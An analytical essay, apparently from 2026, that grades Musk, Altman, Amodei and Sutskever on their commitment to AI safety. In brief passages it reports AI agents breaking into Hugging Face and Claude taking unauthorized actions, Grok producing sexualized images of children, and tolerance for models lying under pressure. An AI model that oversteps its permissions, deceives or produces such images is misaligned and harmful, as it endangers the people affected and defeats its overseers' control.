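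Musk supported one real restriction on his own company. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, the earlier state bill on AI safety, which would have applied to the most expensive models. He said the decision was tough and would upset some people. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Musk's support is better evidence of commitment than the pause letter because xAI was by then building models large enough for the bill to matter. Still, the only consequence for him was some annoyance from his friends in the industry.

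### Safety at xAI

If Musk put preventing a catastrophe first, xAI would probably be at least as careful as its rivals. But the company launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that leading companies usually publish with a major model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized it for this. In August, xAI published a report on the model and a framework for managing risk.

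Musk considers honesty the key to safe AI, yet xAI's framework set a strangely low standard for it. The framework would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

In 2026 two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits wrote to prospective investors in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had acquired xAI. They warned that xAI's poor safety record was an "unpriced risk". Encode, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI had suspected of working with Musk, has an article about the letter on its website, which suggests that Musk was not directing the group.

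Grok has also caused more ordinary harm. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, cites a review by the Canadian Center for Child Protection, which found that Grok had created dozens of sexualized images of children at users' request. xAI has also asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law against AI-generated nude images of people who haven't consented. A person can neglect these harms and still fear extinction. But a company that does a poor job of preventing them gives little reason to trust it with the much harder problem of controlling a superintelligence.

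At the trial Savitt asked Musk whether he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Musk answered, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" He may have been teasing the lawyer, since the usual name is "system card". xAI calls its own version a "model card".

### Musk in September 2026, and his grade

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Musk first called the warning part of a "psy op" and said it seemed "like a setup". He soon changed his mind. According to Legum, Musk more or less agreed that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction, credited himself with long sounding the alarm, and endorsed Amodei's call to pace AI development. He said of the insiders who say their own models are dangerous, "I think we should believe them."

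Musk's business interests don't settle what he meant. xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a slowdown might help it catch up. But SpaceX sells computing capacity to Anthropic, and might sell less of it if Anthropic trained fewer models.

The case for calling Musk a safetyist is stronger than his critics usually admit. He has warned about extinction for 12 years, and he began before he had an AI company of his own to promote. He funded safety research when few rich people did, and he supported a bill that would have regulated xAI. But he also demanded control of OpenAI on terms that would have required others to trust him a great deal. He then started another company in the AI race and ran it with less visible care than the rivals he accuses of recklessness.

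The public record supports placing Musk in the second of the four grades, belief. It doesn't support the third, priority, because it contains no clear case in which he gave up speed, profit or power to reduce the risk. His donations come closest, but he could easily afford them. If xAI held back a finished model because it was too dangerous, while its competitors released theirs, that would be much better evidence.

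### Altman's early warnings

Altman was just as alarmed as Musk at the start. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in a second part he called on governments to regulate its development. That May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

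He also liked to joke about it. In June 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be "great companies". People who think he never meant any of it now often cite the joke. But it isn't strong evidence either way, and many people who work with frightening things joke about them.

In January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, an interviewer asked Altman about the best and worst outcomes of AI. He said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and he wanted far more work on AI safety. But he was more worried in the short term about accidental misuse, so the interview tells us less about how likely he thought extinction was than the famous phrase might suggest. In May he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

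Between the interview and the statement, Altman published a blog post, "Planning for AGI and beyond", which warned that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". He had sent a draft to Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, who replied with detailed objections and later published them. Soares found that Altman had cut or reworded passages so that the post allowed for more points of view, including Soares's own. But he thought Altman hadn't engaged with the arguments enough to change Altman's estimates where the two disagreed. Soares partly blamed himself for not being blunt enough.

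Altman asked one of his harshest critics for comments, which he wouldn't have needed to do if he only wanted to look concerned. He evidently knew the arguments and took some trouble over them. But he may have believed that the risk was real and still given it much less weight than Soares does, because he wasn't persuaded that catastrophe was likely enough to change his plans.

Altman also thought that speed and safety went together. He has long argued that releasing AI to the public is the best way to find and fix its dangers, because people discover problems that a laboratory would miss. This works reasonably well for mistakes that a company can correct, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, but it can't work for a mistake that nobody survives, as David Robinson pointed out when he left OpenAI.

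### Altman on regulation

Altman's views on regulation have changed several times. Some of these positions are his own and one is his company's:

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | Governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI |
| May 2023 | A new federal agency should license the most capable AI and be able to withdraw the license |
| August 2024 | OpenAI opposes SB 1047 and prefers federal rules |
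| May 2025 | Requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" |
| September 2026 | Congress should set consistent safety rules, perhaps with independent auditors |

Altman gave both the 2023 and 2025 answers to Senate committees. They are very hard to reconcile, because a license that a company needs before it can release a model is a form of government approval. He could say that he learned something in between, for example that models like GPT-4 were less dangerous than he had feared. But both times he also told the senators roughly what they wanted to hear. In 2023 senators from both parties were anxious about ChatGPT, while in 2025 the committee's chairman wanted light regulation and a race with China.

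His latest position fits this pattern less well. Altman is among the AI leaders who support pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. He said so in September, when President Trump was writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for them. Vice President Vance found it odd that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse".

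### The board crisis of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. It said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, as Fortune (2023) reported, and gave almost no other explanation. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim CEO. When Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

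On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 95% of OpenAI's employees asked for Altman to return and the board to resign. Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal, and Altman came back, replacing Shear, who had been CEO for about 72 hours.

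Because the board said so little about the firing, other people explained it by labeling those involved. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* repeated a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed source, that the directors and Altman had disagreed about safety, commercialization and the speed of development. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described one director as having "deep ties" to effective altruism, a movement that it said fears AGI could destroy humanity. People soon described the dispute as one between a safety faction that had fired Altman and a speed faction that had brought him back.

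There were reasons to believe this story. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and her fellow director Tasha McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. Some OpenAI executives reportedly wanted the company to cut its ties with the movement, which had become embarrassing after the collapse of FTX. In October Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot, and Altman complained to her about it. During the crisis, when executives warned that the firing could destroy the company, Toner reportedly answered that this outcome might be consistent with OpenAI's mission. The board also approached Anthropic about a merger.

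Shear (2023) quickly contradicted the story, writing on November 20 that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He said he had checked the reasoning before taking the job, and that he wasn't "crazy enough" to take it without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

Some readers inferred from the word "specific" that a more general disagreement about safety must have been involved. That seems like a lot to infer from one word, given what came after it. But Shear had been told the board's reasons only a few hours or days earlier, so he may not have known everything.

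Shear also didn't fit easily into either faction. He had said that September that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, he would like it to move at 1 or 2, so he looked like an excellent choice if the board wanted to slow OpenAI down. But he insisted on keeping the company commercial, and he was "deeply pleased" when Altman returned. In a post that Fortune (2023) quotes, he called the outcome the path that "maximized safety" while doing right by everyone involved.

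Other people didn't keep to one side either. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, voted to fire Altman and then stayed on the new board with the people who had brought him back. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the employees' letter for Altman's return. She later testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Many employees also had a financial reason to sign, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. So the letter doesn't show that 95% of the company wanted to develop AI faster.

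### What the directors and Murati said later

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The board's chairman, Bret Taylor, summarized the findings in 2024 when Toner gave her version on a podcast. According to techyes.pages.dev's *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*, he said the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development, which agrees with Shear's account. But Taylor chaired the board of the company Toner was criticizing, and OpenAI didn't publish the full report.

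McCauley's 2026 testimony was about trust. She said the board had "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior leaders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Murati, who had supported Altman's return, said he would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

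But some of the alleged lies were about safety. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her a new model didn't need to go through the company's safety board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes an earlier incident. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

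Altman denied any intent to deceive. He told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's lawyers had called many of the witnesses against him, and people he had outmaneuvered had reasons to judge him harshly. But Toner and Murati, who took opposite sides in November 2023, described the same kind of behavior.

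The directors had concluded that they couldn't supervise a CEO who didn't tell them the truth, and they were probably not trying to slow AI down that week. But they were supposed to supervise him mainly because AI might be dangerous, and McCauley testified that the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". So the dispute was about honesty, but it mattered partly because of safety. Neither "doomers" nor "accelerationists" describes the people involved well.

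In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a "governance failure", according to California Insider. He had said for years that nobody should have total control over AGI.

### Altman's conduct and his grade

After the crisis, OpenAI became less welcoming to the people most worried about AI safety. In July 2023 it had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Former staff later said the team got far less, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. Campbell's team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, no longer existed by the end of that year. She told the jury that OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without such work. She also said that Musk's xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

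These cases are stronger evidence against Altman's commitment to safety than the fact that he runs an AI company. An executive committed to safety might have good reasons to keep building AI, but it's harder to see why he would break a promise of computing power to his own safety team, or misstate whether a model needed a safety review. Keeping the promise and being accurate about the review would have required relatively little of OpenAI. The details are still open to dispute, since anonymous sources described the first case and Altman contests the second.

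In September 2026 Altman began to promise more. He told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside its competitors, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he then matched Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Amodei's proposal would give evaluators access to models and training much like an employee's.

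He also said that OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases" before any training run that it expects to make its models much more capable. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*, explains that OpenAI's older policies dealt mainly with releasing finished models, and Altman thought they neglected what happens during development. The change is sensible because a dangerous model can do harm inside a company before anyone releases it. Altman also said that pacing doesn't mean stopping.

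Altman admitted that this would have a downside. The benefit he named was continued confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A company can earn confidence by being safe or just by seeming safe, and outsiders could more easily tell which he meant if OpenAI published the safety cases.

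Altman's most expensive decision that month was to postpone OpenAI's stock market listing. He told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with AI safety. OpenAI gave up a chance to raise a great deal of money, and Anthropic went ahead with its own listing two months later. But there are other explanations. Legum quotes the investor Roger McNamee, who thought the American companies were in "panic mode" over cheap Chinese models and wanted the government to ban those models. Delaying a listing also doesn't slow the development of any model. By his account, Altman has only an indirect stake in OpenAI, through the startup incubator he used to run, so the delay cost him personally less than one might think.

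Altman's lack of a significant stake in OpenAI counts somewhat in his favor, because someone who owns so few shares has little reason to talk about extinction to make them more valuable. If he does have a cynical motive, it is more likely to be power than money, since he fought hard to keep his job in 2023.

The evidence for calling Altman a safetyist includes his warnings from before OpenAI existed, his support for pacing when the White House was hostile to it, and the new checks on training. The evidence against it includes the licensing agency he proposed and then in effect disowned, the safety teams that lost their resources, and former colleagues' claims that he misled them about safety reviews.

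Like Musk, Altman has reached the second grade, belief, though he has probably never given the risk as much weight as his most quoted remarks suggest. His decisions since September 2026 are the first that might show he gives safety priority. They will be stronger evidence if OpenAI ever cancels a training run because its safety case failed, and lets a competitor get ahead as a result.

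## Two more disputed cases: Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever

Amodei and Sutskever both left OpenAI to found companies that promised to put safety first. Both had done safety research, which makes them better candidates for committed safetyists than Musk or Altman. But an AI company can be very profitable, so founding one with that promise is weak evidence that the founder is committed to safety. Anthropic is worth more than a trillion dollars, and investors valued Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion when it had no product to sell.

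### Amodei at OpenAI

Amodei started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up medical research. In 2016 he, Paul Christiano and others co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which turned vague worries about AI into problems that researchers could work on. One was how to stop a cleaning robot from switching off its camera if it is rewarded for not seeing any mess.

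In a 2017 interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei said he worked mainly on safety at OpenAI, on a team that so far consisted of him and Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. He hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

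According to Alexander, Amodei led a pro-safety faction that usually lost to Brockman's pro-business one. He left OpenAI in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and five others, and together they founded Anthropic. He thought OpenAI was too careless and he was tired of losing, and these two reasons for leaving are hard to separate.

Amodei's early safety research, like his part in the 2013 debate with Yudkowsky, is good evidence that he believed in the risk. He has also been consistent about the remedy. His 2026 proposals look a lot like Hedley's plan, with companies cooperating first and governments later. However, he now runs one of the companies leading the race he warned about.

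### The labels they refuse

Neither of the Amodeis accepts the label "effective altruist". Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it was a bit outdated. Some readers found this hard to accept because she is married to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. But the label is a poor guide to whether she is a committed safetyist.

Amodei dislikes "doomer" even more. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that it made him very angry, and brought up his father, who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he tells the story again and adds that he survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

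So he isn't a safetyist in the 2018 sense. Much like Bostrom, he thinks slowing AI down would mean that people die whom faster AI could save, and he asks for a slowdown anyway.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to decide in advance which abilities made a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and which safeguards each ability required. If a model gained one of these abilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause, whatever its rivals did.

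In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that part. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that halting training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported.

Kaplan could be right, since if the most careful company paused, a careless one might take the lead. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and OpenAI was well ahead of it. The biggest change was that keeping the promise would now probably require a larger sacrifice, because the models were much closer to being dangerous and the company had much more to lose.

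Amodei's best-known sacrifice came before the policy. In the summer of 2022 he decided not to release a powerful model because he was worried about the risks, and a few months later ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. Futurism accuses him of "mythologizing" the decision. Google was also holding back a chatbot that year, partly to protect its reputation, so an executive could make the same choice without fearing extinction. But Amodei's young start-up needed the attention far more than Google did.

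Anthropic's record in the summer of 2026 was mixed. In June it called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The same month it released Claude Fable 5, which was significantly more capable than its earlier public models. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

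About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training environments to add live monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unauthorized actions. Pausing was right, but it makes the company's earlier confidence look misplaced.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

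According to Fortune (2026), Amodei had already signed the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* letter when he published his own essay on September 12. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

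He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this alone, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
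2. **Coordination among democracies.** The companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They need government support, because some agreements of this kind are legally risky.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

The one step Anthropic took alone, bringing in evaluators, doesn't slow it down. The evaluators take away some of the company's privacy and could embarrass it, and they would make a later promise to slow down much easier to believe. But the steps that would slow Anthropic down all depend on somebody else agreeing first.

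Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He objects that Anthropic was winning that competition, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself. Neither objection requires doubting Amodei's sincerity, since a sincere person can also have too much power.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI escaping human control, "yet races to build it first". The signers accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its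 "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the Center for AI Safety's more detailed charges that Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as one of its main advantages, gave up its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic plainly did give up the promise. Amodei disputes at least the spirit of the lobbying charge. He said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones (Fortune, 2026).

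The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says the center "joined" a coalition. But the center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says it led the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The list of signers is surprising. Max Tegmark, Nate Soares and Holly Elmore want to stop the race to superintelligence, so their signatures make sense. But Émile Torres, who regards much of the AI safety movement as part of the problem, also signed, as did Steven Pinker, who separates AI safety from AI doom. Guillaume Verdon, the once anonymous founder of e/acc, signed too, though presumably not because he thinks Anthropic is building AI too fast. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that thinks its own dominance is good for everyone.

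This makes the statement a better guide to how many people distrust Anthropic than to whether Amodei is a safetyist. Both Elmore, who thinks Amodei isn't safetyist enough, and Verdon, who thinks Amodei is too safetyist, had a reason to sign it.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published twelve days after the statement, Amodei (2026) defended the strategy that the statement attacks. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic tries to show that careful practices are possible, so that other companies copy them to attract staff and customers. He says it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic.

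He admits there is a "real tension" in this strategy. It works best for the company in the lead, but leading also speeds up the field. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

The essay describes some new sacrifices. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its safeguards still aren't good enough. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including some of the most senior people who had been making models more capable, and that it has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until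 it gets better at detecting misuse.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that the offer nearly left him speechless. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control, in which case six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days.

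Even that is generous, as Häggström knows, because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In fact researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would let them work *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets them back by only

*w*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

Suppose the new model doubles the capabilities researchers' speed. A 14-day wait then delays their work by seven days, and six such waits delay it by 42. A 90-day wait would delay it by 45 days each time. If the new model makes them only 1.5 times as fast, the 14-day wait delays their work by less than five days. One other benefit of the rule is that safety researchers can use the new model while the capabilities researchers can't.

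The six-week delay is a more serious sacrifice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up half its lead.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though the essay may not have been the only reason. The company had finished raising more than $81 billion in its public offering 11 days earlier, so revealing the delay couldn't affect the price it got for the shares it sold.

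Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less harsh than Häggström. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and at other times may not have had much choice. The pause in releases could be a case where it had little choice, since even a CEO who never thinks about extinction has reason not to sell a model yet if it might help criminals attack the company's own customers.

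### Different tests for Amodei

Trump's allies have treated Amodei as the face of "doomerism", and some of their anger has little to do with extinction. In the autumn of 2025 he put a $200 million deal at risk by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful purposes", because he wouldn't allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic", according to d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. Amodei took a large risk for a principle, though Claude then rose to the top of the app rankings. But his limits applied to how the military used AI, not to how fast Anthropic developed it.

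Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res (2026), takes the other side in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He isn't sure whether it can be right to build superintelligence on the grounds that you would do it more safely than others. But he thinks anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complains that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon. A year earlier Amodei had been blunter, putting the chance of things going really badly at 25%.

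These critics disagree about Amodei partly because they ask different things of him:

| Critic | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's allies | Does he warn of disaster and ask for rules that slow AI down? | Yes, so he is a doomer |
| Soares | Does he do all he can to end the race? | No |
| Häggström | Would he stop even if his rivals didn't? | No |

All three results could be correct. The test that Trump's allies use is too easy, because a CEO can pass it by giving speeches. Häggström's test is so hard that hardly any builder could pass it, and it wouldn't show whether Amodei differs from Musk.

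On the four grades of concern, Amodei clearly has the belief. He has also done more than Musk or Altman to reach the fourth grade, conduct, since Anthropic has given up some speed and probably some revenue. The third grade, priority, is harder to judge. A six-week delay shows that Amodei will give up something for safety, but not that he ranks safety above keeping Anthropic near the front. He calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Unlike the 2023 policy, that promise has no threshold an outsider could check.

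His wealth doesn't settle the matter either. At the opening share price, the seven founders were worth an average of $26.7 billion on paper, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That would still leave them more than $5 billion each. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive, but it isn't evidence about whether he wants power.

Amodei would count as a committed safetyist if Anthropic paused alone, to its own disadvantage. For example, it might decide in January that its security still isn't good enough and keep waiting while OpenAI overtakes it. Adopting the 60-day wait without its rivals would also be strong evidence. If Anthropic went ahead with a training run over its embedded evaluators' objections, Amodei would belong with Musk and Altman in the second grade.

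### Sutskever at OpenAI

Sutskever became known for making AI more capable. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the modern AI boom, and then became OpenAI's chief scientist. In July 2023 he and Jan Leike started the Superalignment team, which hoped to learn within four years how to control superintelligence.

People can't reliably check work they don't understand. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns and others tried to study this problem in advance by using a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor and a strong one in place of the superintelligence. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. Many of those answers were wrong, but GPT-4 still did better than the weaker model. With some adjustments, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

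This was encouraging, but the method worked less well for training a model to predict which answers people prefer. GPT-4 also wasn't trying to fool its supervisor, as a dangerous superintelligence might.

In November 2023 Sutskever voted with three other directors to fire Altman. He later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Three days after the firing he said he deeply regretted his part in it and signed the employees' letter asking for Altman's return.

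The vote took some courage, since Sutskever turned against a powerful colleague at a company he had helped to found. But the memo fits the view that the dispute was more about honesty than about how fast to develop AI. His reversal is also hard to interpret, since he may have given in to pressure, or he may have thought, as Rosie Campbell did, that OpenAI's collapse would be worse for safety than Altman's return.

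### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. Its only goal and product was a safe superintelligence, and its founders said their business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to advance AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Accelerationists also want to advance capabilities quickly. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* would prohibit SSI's only planned product until scientists agreed it was safe.

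Some effective altruists had doubts from the start. One saw a disturbing pattern in which an unhappy engineer leaves an AI company, founds a supposedly safer one, and ends up adding another competitor to the race. Another asked whether the founders objected only to short-term pressure and still hoped to make a fortune from AGI. A third didn't see why anyone should trust Sutskever to resist commercial pressure when he had just helped Altman return to OpenAI. (Someone replied that the pressure on him then had been more social than commercial.)

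SSI has kept its promise in one respect. For two years it published no research and sold nothing, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy the company, but Sutskever refused. Gross left that June, and Sutskever became CEO.

SSI does without customers, but it still faces commercial pressure. By July 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). One of its first investors was Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI causes deaths. In July the chipmaker Nvidia bought a large stake, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, later opposed Amodei's call to slow down, according to Parekh. The investors' money matters even if they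 never interfere, because a company that needs several billion dollars more has to keep investors like them interested.

Going without revenue isn't strong evidence of concern for safety either. Mira Murati also raised $2 billion in 2025 for a start-up that hadn't released a product. Investors will evidently pay a famous researcher to work without commercial pressure, whether or not the researcher worries about extinction.

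Sutskever has also reconsidered part of the plan, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually so that people could see what was coming. In August 2026 an investor hinted that a first model was close, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might be about to reveal its product. Releasing a model wouldn't necessarily break the company's promise, since a safety-minded founder could have good reasons to do it, but rushing one out to satisfy investors would.

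SSI's secrecy makes Sutskever the hardest of the four men to grade. It may prevent rivals from copying discoveries that would speed up the race. But it also means that other companies can't use whatever SSI has learned about safety, and that nobody outside SSI can check whether it is keeping safety ahead of capabilities, as its founders promised.

Sutskever belongs in the second grade, belief, on the public evidence. He moved from making AI more capable to working on how to control it, and he put safety in his company's name. But he is not known to have slowed his own work because it was dangerous. His grade would rise if SSI finished a powerful model, couldn't show that it was safe, and held it back while investors wanted a return. The case would be stronger if SSI also published its reasons.
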